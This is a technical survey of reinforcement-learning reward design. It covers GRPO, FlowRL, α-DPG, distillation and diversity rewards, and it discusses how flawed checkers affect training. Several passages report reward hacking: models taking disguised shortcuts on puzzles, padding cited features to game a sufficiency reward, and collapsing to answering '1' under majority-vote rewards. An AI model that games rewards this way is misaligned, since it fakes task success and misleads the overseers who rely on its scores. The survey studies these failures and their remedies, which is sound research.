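On 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5 family, took 368 shortcuts, while GPT-5 took four. GPT-5 mini took none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. Nearly all the shortcuts came on the harder half of the puzzles. Some were disguised. One of GPT-5's answers was written as a rule, but its condition was a list of named cars.

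No model trained without pass/fail rewards took a shortcut. This is only weak evidence that these rewards cause shortcuts, because the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. Two of the three open Olmo models trained on pass/fail rewards also took no shortcuts. The third, Olmo 3.1, was trained on these rewards for longer than its predecessor and took 13 shortcuts.

In a more convincing, controlled experiment, the researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, with a maximum reward of 10. One copy was rewarded using the ordinary check, and its scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the ordinary score kept rising while the renamed score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points. The other copy was rewarded using the renamed check, and its gap stayed near zero.

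### A leaky test suite that did little damage

Training does not always make a checker's flaws worse. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 MBPP tasks, using the original tests as the reward in one set of runs and about 105 automatically generated tests per task in another. The two sets were otherwise the same, with five random seeds and 400 steps for each version. Zhang preregistered the main comparisons.

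The weaker tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points. They accepted 2,821 outputs that the larger suite rejected, and Zhang judged 47.57% of these to be wrong programs rather than artefacts of the tests. Yet false acceptances were as common at the start of training as at the end, and training for twice as long did not increase them. On new tasks, the model trained with the weaker tests scored only 0.20 points lower than the model trained with the larger suite. The untrained model already made the same mistakes, so Zhang concludes that the reward selected existing errors and did not teach the model to exploit the tests.

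The results may differ from those on the train puzzles because listing names works on every puzzle, whereas a false acceptance in MBPP is usually a separate bug in a separate task. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a similar difficulty. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, and found it harder than expected to produce hacking by reinforcement learning. It suspects that the Qwen 3 models it used tend not to generalise hacking from one problem to another. Zhang's models were also small and trained only briefly, so larger models or longer training could give different results.

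Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task from the model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. This count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the number of false acceptances rewarded in training, so a test that takes little compute can help predict where they will occur.

### Training against checkers with known errors

Studies like Zhang's must measure the damage with another imperfect test. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) avoids this problem by using a task in which a program can compute every output's true score. An access-control policy allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested, and the language model has to explain a decision by citing the features responsible. The features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to check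 them all.

A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values settles the decision, whatever the other features are. It is minimal if dropping any feature would make it insufficient. The program finds every minimal sufficient set and gives an explanation the score

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The precision, *P*, is the share of cited features that belong to any minimal set. The recall, *R*, is the largest share of a single minimal set that the explanation covers. The full reward also subtracts penalties for excess length and stating the wrong decision. If three features settle a decision, citing exactly those three scores 1. Citing those three plus five others gives a precision of 3/8 and a recall of 1, for a score of 0.55.

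The researchers degraded this reward in seven ways, one of them at three strengths. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps on each version while the exact program scored every rollout in the background. The table shows the true score on 96 decisions from policies that the model had not seen in training. Every run started at 0.731. Where the table gives two values, they come from runs with different random seeds.

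| Reward used in training | Its flaw | True score after training | Steps with no signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores padding if the cited set is sufficient | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
| Recall only | Ignores precision | 0.692 | 75 |
| Outcome only | Checks the decision but not the reasons | 0.714 | 137 |
| Noise, 5% | Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.821 | 0 |
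| Noise, 15% | Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.678, 0.648 | 0 |
| Noise, 30% | Misreads 30% of features at random | 0.641 | 0 |
| Outdated policy | Lacks one rule | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses related features | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 |
| Language model judge | May misread which features an explanation cites | 0.865 | 26 |

The sufficiency reward led to specification gaming. Adding a feature never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so the model padded its explanations with extra features. In one of the two runs, the average number of cited features rose from 5.1 to 8.6. In the other, the proxy score on unseen decisions reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. The recall-only reward has the same weakness and also led to padding.

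The outcome-only reward, the closest to an ordinary exact match, failed for a different reason. Nearly every rollout already stated the right decision, so rewards within most groups were identical and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. Noise did more harm than the 15% tolerance would suggest because it applied to each feature separately. With ten features and 15% noise, about 80% of explanations contain at least one misreading.

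The last three rewards did little harm because they rarely changed which of two explanations ranked higher. The researchers had measured this on constructed examples, without training a model. Their selection error is the probability that a reward prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. It was 0.504 for outcome only, no better than a coin flip, and 0.208 for sufficiency, but only 0.030 for one version of the coarse categories. They also recorded whether each reward was optimistic, meaning that it overestimated quality on average, or pessimistic. The loss in true score, compared with exact training, roughly followed

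$$\text{loss} \approx \beta \, s \, u$$

where *s* is the selection error and *u* is the share of steps in which the group's rewards differed. The fitted β was 1.81 for optimistic rewards and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. With a selection error of 0.2 and differing rewards in 60% of steps, the predicted losses are 0.22 and 0.09. An optimistic reward pays for some bad behaviour, which the policy can then move towards. A pessimistic one mostly fails to credit good behaviour, which wastes some of the signal.

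The exact numbers are unreliable because the researchers fitted the formula to 13 runs that had already finished. When they repeated the work with different software and a second model, the sufficiency reward lowered the true score in all ten runs, and by more than two standard errors in seven. But the drops were smaller, between 0.017 and 0.096 compared with 0.218 originally, and several planned tests failed to explain why. The size of the drop did depend on the model's starting ability. It grew from 0.017 to 0.087 when the researchers gave the second model more preliminary training, perhaps because a model must be fairly competent before it can exploit the reward.

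Arunkumar and colleagues recommend measuring a reward's selection error before training, and choosing a pessimistic reward over an optimistic one when some error is unavoidable. Rewards for sufficiency or recall should include a precision term, and an outcome-only reward should not be used to teach reasons. A language model can serve as a judge once its rankings have passed an exact audit. Aggregate scores on a new task may not reveal that a model pads its citations. On real access policies, the model trained for sufficiency cited nearly every feature and still had the highest average *F*₁ of the models tested.

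### What training records cannot reveal

An audit of this kind needs examples whose true quality is known. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved that the records of a training run cannot, in general, replace such examples. Their proof compares two situations with the same checker, one in which every accepted output is correct and one in which some are wrong. Training uses only the checker's verdicts, so the prompts, outputs, rewards and gradients follow the same distribution in both situations, and an alarm based on those records would go off equally often. By the same argument, no correction based on the records alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking correct answers.

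The result means no guarantee can cover every possible pattern of errors. A person reading the outputs may still notice that some are wrong, but only by using knowledge of the task that isn't in the checker's verdicts.

The same paper analyses when wrong outputs that the checker accepts become more common. Let *p* be the probability that the checker accepts an output, and *q* the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. If the checker never rejects a correct answer, the probability of a correct answer is *p*(1 − *q*). Suppose training raises *p* from 0.60 to 0.80 and *q* from 0.30 to 0.60. The average reward rises by 0.20, but the probability of a correct answer falls from 0.42 to 0.32.

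Two effects determine whether *q* grows. First, accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share, so a large share tends to reinforce itself. Since a correct answer and an accepted error both earn 1, this resembles the analysis by Sinha and colleagues, in which the likelier of two equally rewarded answers gains on the other. Second, outputs have features in common, so an update that favours correct answers over rejected ones may also favour accepted errors over correct answers, or the reverse. In simulations, correctness rose along with the reward when *q* began at 10%, rose and then fell when it began at 30%, and fell throughout when it began at 50%.

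The proposed remedy, projected audit correction, uses audits that reveal whether an accepted output is really correct. It adds a correction *u* to the ordinary update:

$$u = -\lambda \left( h - \frac{h \cdot g}{\|g\|^2}\, g \right)$$

Here *g* is the gradient of the expected reward, *h* is the gradient of the probability of the audited errors, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Subtracting the part of *h* that lies along *g* keeps the correction from changing how fast the acceptance rate grows. Any probability that the correction takes from accepted errors then goes to correct answers. The guarantee holds only if the audits cover all the errors the policy produces, the correction is strong enough, and the checker never rejects a correct answer.

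Moya and colleagues tested the method on a model with half a billion parameters that had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The checker compared only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint in which those two digits were right and the earlier ones were wrong, so the model could pass by copying it. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the researchers audited every accepted output, and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. The conditions were favourable because the researchers had trained the model to copy the hint some of the time before GRPO began, which made the exploit easy to find, and because the audits were free of errors.

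### When the reference is the model's own majority answer

Reference answers are expensive to collect, so some methods take them from the model itself. The policy answers a question several times, and every rollout that agrees with the most common answer earns 1. For answers *z*₁ to *z*_G,

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } z_i = \text{mode}(z_1, \dots, z_G) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

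Rewarding answers that match the majority can work when the model is usually right. If the right answer has a probability of 60% and a single wrong answer has the other 40%, the majority of nine rollouts is right 73% of the time. If the probabilities are reversed, the majority is right only 27% of the time, and training mostly reinforces the wrong answer.

Because the reward measures agreement between rollouts, a policy that answers "1" to every question earns the maximum reward on every rollout. All the advantages are then zero, so the reward doesn't move the policy away from that answer. The updates can also push a policy toward this behavior gradually. If five rollouts in a group of eight answer 1 and the other three give the correct answer, 7, the advantages are +0.77 for each wrong answer and −1.29 for each right one.

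Majority rewards have nevertheless produced gains. In *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*, Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2026) derived Coherence-GRPO from a game between the policy and a target distribution. The method pools the answers to a question and to a paraphrase of it, then uses the most common answer as the reference. A variant, Pairwise-GRPO, rewards each rollout for its average agreement with the whole pool. It needs only a measure of similarity between outputs, so it suits questions whose answers vary in wording. The table shows accuracy on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

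| Model | Before training | Coherence-GRPO | Pairwise-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.06% | 80.36% | 79.61% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.19% | 69.37% | 72.71% |
| Phi-3-mini | 73.69% | 81.50% | 82.87% |

The gains range from 3.18 to 9.18 percentage points, and training used no reference answers. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Coherence-GRPO made almost no difference for two of the models and added about one point for the third. Pairwise-GRPO added between 2.4 and 13.5 points.

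Paraphrasing the questions does not prevent this exploit, because a model that always gives the same answer is still consistent across paraphrases. The GSM8K runs may have avoided collapse because the models already answered most questions correctly at the start and trained only briefly. Training used two questions per step for 3,200 steps, fewer questions than the GSM8K training set contains.

Longer training with majority rewards has sharply reduced accuracy even as the reward rose. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 7,500 competition problems. The model earned one point for matching the majority answer and another for correct formatting. Its average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, almost the maximum of 2, while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. By the end, it was answering "1" to nearly every problem, which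 was correct for about 2.4% of them. In one example, a model trained this way correctly worked out that the answer was −5/3 and then wrote 1 in the answer box.

That mismatch may arise because the KL penalty adds up over tokens, while the reward depends only on the answer. Changing a short answer therefore incurs a much smaller penalty than changing a long chain of reasoning. In the researchers' measurements, the answer tokens moved away from the reference model much faster than the reasoning tokens did.

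Their remedy, outcome masking, computes the reward from the answers but trains the model only on the reasoning and formatting tokens. The full method, OM-GRPO, also replaces the all-or-nothing vote with the share of the group that gave the same answer. To estimate that share better, the model reads pairs of its own solutions and gives a short answer after each pair, which adds votes without generating more long solutions.

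OM-GRPO remained stable over ten passes through the data, and removing the mask brought the collapse back. With a partial mask, training stayed stable when answer tokens received a quarter of the usual signal, declined gradually at half, and collapsed quickly at three quarters. Across nine benchmarks, the 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 35.19% with OM-GRPO and 35.55% with true reference answers. Majority voting reached 32.64%, even at its best checkpoint before the collapse. A 14-billion-parameter model did better under majority voting, but its accuracy still fell from a peak of 79.77% to 75.09%. With OM-GRPO, it finished at 80.25%.

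Ye and colleagues present a proof that masking prevents collapse, but they assume that collapsing the reasoning would incur too large a KL penalty. A constant answer still earns the full reward under OM-GRPO. The policy could reach it by learning to end its reasoning with "so the answer is 1", because the mask covers only the tokens inside the answer box. They found no sign of this in their experiments.

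## Matching a target distribution over whole outputs

Exact-match training with a KL penalty has a target distribution that its designer usually did not choose. In other methods, the designer first specifies how probable each possible output should be, then trains the policy to sample outputs with those probabilities.

### Distributional control

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, applied this idea to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They allowed two kinds of constraint. A pointwise constraint applies to every text, for example that it must be about sports. A distributional constraint applies to the texts as a whole, for example that half of them must mention a female character. Many distributions satisfy such constraints, so the method picks the one closest to the original model in KL divergence. That distribution has the form

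$$p(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, \exp\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i \phi_i(y)\Big)$$

where φ*ᵢ*(*y*) is 1 if the text has feature *i* and 0 otherwise, and λ*ᵢ* is a weight for that feature. Suppose the original model mentions female characters in 20% of its texts. To reach 50%, texts that mention them must become four times as likely relative to the others, so λ is log 4, or about 1.39. Within each of the two groups, the texts keep their original proportions. For a pointwise constraint, λ grows without limit and the target becomes the filtered model. To find the weights, a program samples texts from the original model and adjusts λ until the reweighted sample has the required averages.

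The formula gives the relative probability of any two texts, but no practical way to sample from the target. Khalifa and colleagues therefore trained a policy to approximate the target by minimising forward KL divergence. Their algorithm samples texts from a second distribution *q*, which starts as the original model, and weights each text's update by *p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*). Whenever the policy gets closer to the target than *q* is, the policy replaces *q*.

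Korbak and colleagues later found that distribution matching has the same noisy gradients as reinforcement learning, and they applied a standard remedy, subtracting a baseline. If the samples come from the policy π itself, the ratio *p*(*y*)/π(*y*) averages 1, so subtracting 1 centres the weights at zero. A text at half its target probability then gets a weight of +1, and a text at twice its target probability gets −0.5. These weights work like advantages, except that a text's weight falls as the policy produces it more often, while an exact-match reward would stay the same.

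### FlowRL and the unknown constant

A mathematics problem usually comes with a reward for each output, not a list of features. *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses that reward to define a target distribution, in which each output's probability is proportional to *e*^(β*r*(*y*)). The version used in training also multiplies each output's weight by its probability under the reference model, which gives the tilted distribution of ordinary KL-penalised training. Here β multiplies the reward, so it corresponds to 1/β in the earlier formulas.

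The difficulty is the constant *Z* that makes the probabilities add up to 1, because it is a sum over every possible text. FlowRL handles it with a method from generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which build objects such as molecules step by step and aim to produce each one in proportion to its reward. If the policy matches the target exactly, then for every output

$$\log Z + \log \pi(y) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) - \beta r(y) = 0$$

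The trajectory-balance loss is the square of the left-hand side. A small network predicts log *Z* from the prompt and learns alongside the policy.

Suppose a reference model gives two correct answers probabilities of 40% and 20%, and wrong answers a combined 40%. With β = 2, the target probabilities are about 61% and 31% for the correct answers and 8% for the wrong ones, and log *Z* is 1.58. If the policy has drifted to 75%, 17% and 8%, the left-hand side is +0.20 for the first correct answer and −0.59 for the second. The update therefore lowers the probability of the first and raises that of the second, although both earn a reward of 1.

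Zhu and colleagues prove that the basic loss has the same expected gradient as reverse KL divergence to the target, so in theory FlowRL is very close to ordinary training with a KL penalty coefficient of 1/β. They set β to 15, which gives a coefficient of about 0.067.

The practical algorithm differs more. It normalises rewards within each group, corrects for samples from a slightly outdated policy, and divides each log-probability by the output's length. Without that division, gradients exploded on outputs of up to 8,000 tokens. But the division also changes the target. If every output has *L* tokens, the loss is zero when

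$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{L \beta r(y)}$$

For outputs of 1,000 tokens, the reward therefore counts a thousand times as much as the stated β implies.

### Replacing the constant with a group average

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, tested whether the network that predicts log *Z* was useful. They replaced its output with random numbers, and average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks went from 35.63% to 36.19%. This is less surprising given that log *Z* is the same for every output to a prompt, so in the basic loss it acts as a baseline, which affects the noise in the gradient but not its average. The noise was severe in FlowRL's public training logs, where the size of the gradient exceeded one million in 55 of 421 steps.

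GFlowRL drops the network and estimates log *Z* from the rollouts instead. Each rollout gives an estimate, β*r*(*y*) − log(π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)), and these estimates are all equal once the policy matches the target. In the example above they are 1.37, 2.16 and 1.61, and average 1.52 over the policy's samples. GFlowRL uses the group's average, much as GRPO uses the average reward. Apart from its length normalisation and clipping, it is close to GRPO with the KL penalty inside the reward.

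The table shows average accuracy on the six benchmarks. The last two models activate only some of their parameters for each token, which makes training less stable.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | FlowRL | GFlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.0% | 32.5% | 35.6% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 74.5% | 75.8% | Did not converge | 78.3% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 81.3% | 82.4% | Did not converge | 83.4% |

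Zhu and colleagues report 48.4% with FlowRL and 38.3% with GRPO for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. On programming contests from Codeforces, a 7-billion-parameter model reached a rating of 1,313 with GRPO, 1,549 with FlowRL and 1,646 with GFlowRL. When a language model scored the variety of solutions from 1 to 5, GRPO received 1.21, FlowRL 2.64 and GFlowRL 3.93.

It is doubtful that matching the target explains these gains. FlowRL did worse than GRPO on one of the six benchmarks, by ten points for the 7-billion-parameter model. Without the correction for outdated samples, FlowRL's average fell to 26.7%, well below GRPO's. The GRPO baseline may also have been weak, since GRPO lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's score on Minerva from 27.0% to 19.0%.

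FlowRL matched the target distribution poorly in two direct tests. Liu and colleagues found that its samples were close to uniform on a synthetic target with three separate peaks. In Sinha and colleagues' grid experiment, where four regions were equally good, FlowRL put most of its probability on one of them, as GRPO did.

### Dividing the reward by frequency

Sinha and colleagues proposed a simpler correction. Inverse probability scaling divides each reward by the outcome's frequency in the group, which cancels the extra gain that likelier outcomes get in ordinary training. In their idealised model, with rewards that are never negative, the policy then settles at

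$$p_i = \frac{r_i}{\sum_k r_k}$$

Probability here is proportional to the reward, not to its exponential, so an outcome with a reward of 1 becomes twice as likely as one with a reward of 0.5.

Suppose a group of eight contains six copies of one correct answer and two of another. The frequencies are 0.75 and 0.25, so the scaled rewards are 1.33 and 4. After GRPO's normalisation, the common answer has an advantage of −0.58 and the rare one has an advantage of +1.73. Without scaling, all eight advantages would be zero.

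The researchers tested the method on HypoSpace, a benchmark in which each problem has a known, finite set of valid answers. On causal inference, where the model proposes causal graphs that fit some data, the trained policy produced 43.9% of the valid answers, compared with 16.0% for GRPO and 12.8% for FlowRL. On reconstructing three-dimensional structures from their top views, it produced 90.0%, compared with 31.6% for GRPO and 26.9% for FlowRL.

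This method works only when some rollouts share an outcome. If all eight rollouts are different texts and each counts as its own outcome, each has a frequency of 1/8, every reward grows by the same factor, and normalisation removes the effect. A designer therefore has to decide which outputs count as the same outcome, and the method does not encourage variety among those outputs. In a test with two equally rewarded destinations, the policy kept visiting both but settled on a few routes to each.

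Estimating frequencies from a small group is also unreliable. With only light limits on the scaling, the share of causal inference answers found rose from 17.6% with groups of four to 41.0% with groups of 16, but fell to 32.1% with groups of 32, where very rare outcomes can receive huge rewards.

### Aiming directly at the filtered model

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, take the filtered model as their explicit target. Since reverse KL divergence to that target is infinite, they use α-divergences, a family that runs from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL at α = 1. Their method, α-DPG, scores each rollout as

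$$\left(\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}\right)^{1-\alpha} - 1$$

where *p* is the filtered model. It caps the score at 10 and subtracts the average score of the prompt's other rollouts. To calculate *p*, it needs the reference model's accuracy on each problem, which it estimates from the four rollouts it already has. More precise estimates from 128 samples brought no clear benefit.

Wrong answers always score −1. If the model gives a correct answer a quarter of its target probability, the answer scores +3 when α = 0, +1 when α = 0.5 and almost 0 when α = 0.999. If the model gives it four times its target probability, the scores for the same values of α are −0.75, −0.5 and almost 0. So when α is near 1, correct answers all score nearly the same, and the method behaves much like ordinary pass/fail training.

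The divergence itself shows the same trade-off. For a policy with accuracy ρ, it splits into two parts:

$$D_\alpha(\pi, p) = \frac{1-\rho^\alpha}{\alpha(1-\alpha)} + \rho^\alpha D_\alpha(\pi_{\text{correct}}, p)$$

The first part penalises wrong answers, and the second compares the policy's mixture of correct answers with the target's. At 50% accuracy, the first part rises from about 0.69 near α = 0 to about 50 at α = 0.99. The second part stays finite as α approaches 1, so the penalty for wrong answers dominates when α is close to 1.

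The experiment used Lean, a proof assistant that checks formal proofs automatically. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter theorem-proving model on about 10,000 problems and tested it on another 200.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, KL penalty of 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
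| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

Low values of α kept the coverage that GRPO lost, which fits Dymetman's expectation that such objectives reward coverage over concentration. They also lowered pass@1 by about eight points. Each test problem is worth half a point, so α = 0.25 covered 15 more problems than unpenalised GRPO but only three more than GRPO with a strong KL penalty. The penalty therefore achieves most of the same gain in coverage. On one problem, all 16 attempts by the GRPO model gave the same proof.

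The method is unstable at low α without the cap on scores. The evidence comes from one model and one kind of task, and Kruszewski and colleagues leave open whether α matters because it changes which policy is best or because it changes how training proceeds.

### When the target is another model

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model. In the older method, the teacher writes the outputs and the student learns to predict them, which minimises forward KL divergence. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the outputs and receives the reward

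$$r(y) = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y)}$$

The average of this reward is minus the reverse KL divergence from student to teacher, so maximising it matches the student to the teacher. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 50% and the student gives it 25%, the reward for that token is +0.69. If the teacher gives it 1% and the student gives it 50%, the reward is −3.91. The reward for a whole output is the sum over its tokens.

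The student gets feedback on the text it writes, including text that follows its own mistakes. However, the teacher's probabilities may be unreliable on text unlike the teacher's own.

Huang and colleagues compared the noise in the two methods' gradients. When student and teacher are identical, every log-ratio is zero, so the on-policy gradient is zero for every sample, while the older method's gradient is zero only on average. When the models are far apart, the on-policy gradient can be the noisier one, because the log-ratio has no lower limit.

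Suppose only two outputs, A and B, are possible, and the student's one parameter is the log-odds of B. The student gives B a probability of 10%, while the teacher gives it one in a million. With on-policy distillation, a sample of A contributes about −0.01 to the gradient and a sample of B about −10.4, so the average is −1.0 and the standard deviation is 3.1. With the older method, nearly every sample is A and contributes −0.1, so the standard deviation is 0.001. As the teacher's probability for B approaches zero, the standard deviation keeps growing with on-policy distillation and approaches zero with the older method. Huang and colleagues prove that the ratio between the two variances can become arbitrarily large under certain conditions.

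### Sampling in proportion to a faulty reward

If a reward overrates some outputs, a policy that maximises it should produce only those outputs. A policy that matches an exponential target keeps some of the others. For two outputs that are equally likely under the reference model and whose proxy rewards differ by *d*, the target ratio is

$$\frac{p(y_1)}{p(y_2)} = e^{\beta d}$$

Suppose a sound answer has a true quality of 1 but a proxy reward of 0.8, while a padded answer has a true quality of 0.5 and a proxy reward of 1. The reference model produces each answer half the time.

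| Policy | Share of padded answers | Average proxy reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Proportional to reward | 56% | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Exponential target, β = 8 | 83% | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| Exponential target, β = 15 | 95% | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Pure maximisation | 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Every trained policy scores higher on the proxy and lower on true quality than the reference model, so matching limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. Matching protects more when the reference model rarely produces the overrated answer. If padded answers start at 1%, the target with β = 15 raises them only to 17%, while pure maximisation still raises them to 100%.

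The practical algorithms weaken this protection. Length normalisation multiplies the exponent by the number of tokens, so an answer that is overrated even slightly can dominate the target. FlowRL's group normalisation also removes the size of the error. In a group split evenly between the two answers, the normalised rewards are +1 and −1 whether the original gap was 0.2 or 0.002.

When a pass/fail checker accepts wrong answers, they earn the same reward as right ones. The filtered model keeps accepted answers in their original proportions, so if 10% of the reference model's accepted answers are wrong, 10% of the target's are too. Inverse probability scaling instead gives every accepted outcome an equal share. If the checker accepts one right answer and nine different wrong ones, the target is wrong 90% of the time, however rare those errors were before training. Sinha and colleagues warn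 that preserving diversity can preserve bad outcomes if the reward favours them. Distillation carries an equivalent risk, because a student that matches its teacher perfectly makes the same mistakes just as often.

### Do moral questions need varied answers?

In *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether distribution matching suits moral reasoning, where people can defend different answers to the same dilemma. They used MoReBench, a benchmark that scores responses against criteria written by people. Its Public part contains everyday dilemmas, and its Theory part requires reasoning within a given ethical framework, such as utilitarianism.

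The reward was the weighted share of desirable criteria that a response met, minus the weighted share of undesirable ones. GPT-5 was too expensive to use as the judge during training, so the researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to imitate its verdicts. The small judge agreed with GPT-5 87% of the time on Public and 69% on Theory. The researchers compared FlowRL with four reward-maximising algorithms, including DAPO, a refinement of GRPO. The table gives the average score for a single response.

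| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, Public | Qwen2.5-7B, Theory | Llama-3.1-8B, Public | Llama-3.1-8B, Theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| PPO | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| GRPO | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| FlowRL | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

DAPO scored highest throughout, and FlowRL always beat GRPO. The scores of the reward-maximising algorithms differ more from each other than DAPO's, the best of them, differ from FlowRL's, so the details of the algorithm seem to matter more than whether it maximises reward or matches a target distribution.

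Zhang and colleagues also mapped 500 high-reward responses per question by meaning. In the six cases they show, responses to moral questions formed tighter clusters than solutions to math problems. When they asked whether a fashion blogger should praise a poor dress in return for career opportunities, the sampled responses from three algorithms all weighed the same two options and recommended an honest but constructive review. The researchers conclude that alignment tasks do not inherently require algorithms that preserve diversity.

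The results support the narrower conclusion that a model can score well on these criteria without giving varied answers. An average score gives no credit for variety across responses, so it cannot show whether a policy represents several defensible views. The criteria may have caused the clustering, since a response that covers every listed consideration will score well whichever view it defends. FlowRL is also a weak test of distribution matching because it matched known targets poorly in the synthetic experiments.

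## Rewards computed from how often each category appears

A designer who wants half of all solutions in Spanish can set a target for that share rather than a probability for every possible text. A program can estimate each language's actual share by counting rollouts, without knowing the constant *Z*. The estimates are rough because a group usually contains only 8 to 32 rollouts, and they provide no information about categories missing from the group.

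### Choosing evenly from a list

Language models are bad at picking at random. In *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues (2025) asked three commercial models 100 times each to select a country from a list. GPT-4o chose Japan in 75% of its answers, Claude Sonnet 3.5 chose Japan in 87%, and Gemini 2.5 chose Germany in 82%. With the list shuffled before each request, GPT-4o and Claude still chose Japan about 70% of the time.

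Their remedy, Group-Aware Policy Optimization (GAPO), is GRPO with a reward that depends on the whole group. If the list has *L* items and *f* is an item's share of the group's valid answers, a rollout that names this item earns

$$r = 1 - \left(f - \frac{1}{L}\right)$$

and a rollout that names anything not on the list earns −1. With four items, an answer given by five rollouts out of eight earns 0.625, and an answer given once earns 1.125. The lowest possible reward for a valid answer is 1/*L*, so the policy cannot gain by leaving the list for the sake of variety.

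The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on random lists of 4 to 12 items. On ten new lists from subjects absent from training, the trained models chose among the items almost evenly. Their average Jensen–Shannon divergence from an even split (zero is a perfect match) was below 0.1, while every untrained model scored above 0.3.

The effect extended to prompts without a list. When asked 500 times to name an item such as a city or a celebrity, the 32-billion-parameter model gave an average of 147 different answers per category, up from 24 before training. It also told several different jokes instead of repeating the same one about atoms almost every time. On about 200 GSM8K questions, its accuracy fell from 83.5% to 77.2% under a strict checker but rose from 86.5% to 90.5% under one that looks for the answer more flexibly. Training therefore seems to have disrupted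 the model's formatting more than its arithmetic.

GAPO's reward treats every valid answer as equally good. That suits a list of countries, but not tasks where some answers are better than others or where the designer wants unequal shares.

### Deriving a reward from a distance

Kulkarni and colleagues showed that GAPO is one case of a general recipe. Their method, MaD-RL, gives higher rewards to rollouts from categories that are below their target share, and the size of each reward follows from the choice of distance. Let *P*(*z*) be the policy's probability of producing category *z*, *P*\*(*z*) the target, and *D* any differentiable measure of the distance between them. The fastest way to reduce *D* is to move the parameters in the direction

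$$-\nabla_\theta D = \sum_z \left(-\frac{\partial D}{\partial P(z)}\right) \nabla_\theta P(z)$$

A category's probability is the total probability of the outputs in it, so its gradient is an average over sampled outputs, counting only those that a fixed classifier *f* puts in category *z*:

$$\nabla_\theta P(z) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(y) = z\}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

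Substituting this into the sum gives

$$-\nabla_\theta D = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(f(y))\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big], \qquad r(z) = -\frac{\partial D}{\partial P(z)}$$

This is the ordinary reinforcement learning update with *r* as the reward. A category's reward is the rate at which the distance would shrink if the policy produced slightly more of that category. Adding the same constant to every category's reward leaves the average update unchanged, so Kulkarni and colleagues choose constants that make the reward zero for a category exactly on target.

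Squared L2 distance is half the sum of the squared gaps between each category's target and observed shares. Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of the KL divergences of *P*\* and *P* from their midpoint *M* = (*P*\* + *P*)/2. The table applies all four tested distances to a group of eight rollouts, with five in category A, two in B, one in C and none in D. The target share is a quarter for each category.

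| Distance | Reward for a category | A (5 of 8) | B (2 of 8) | C (1 of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared L2 | *P*\* − *P* | −0.375 | 0 | +0.125 |
| Forward KL | *P*\*/*P* − 1 | −0.60 | 0 | +1.00 |
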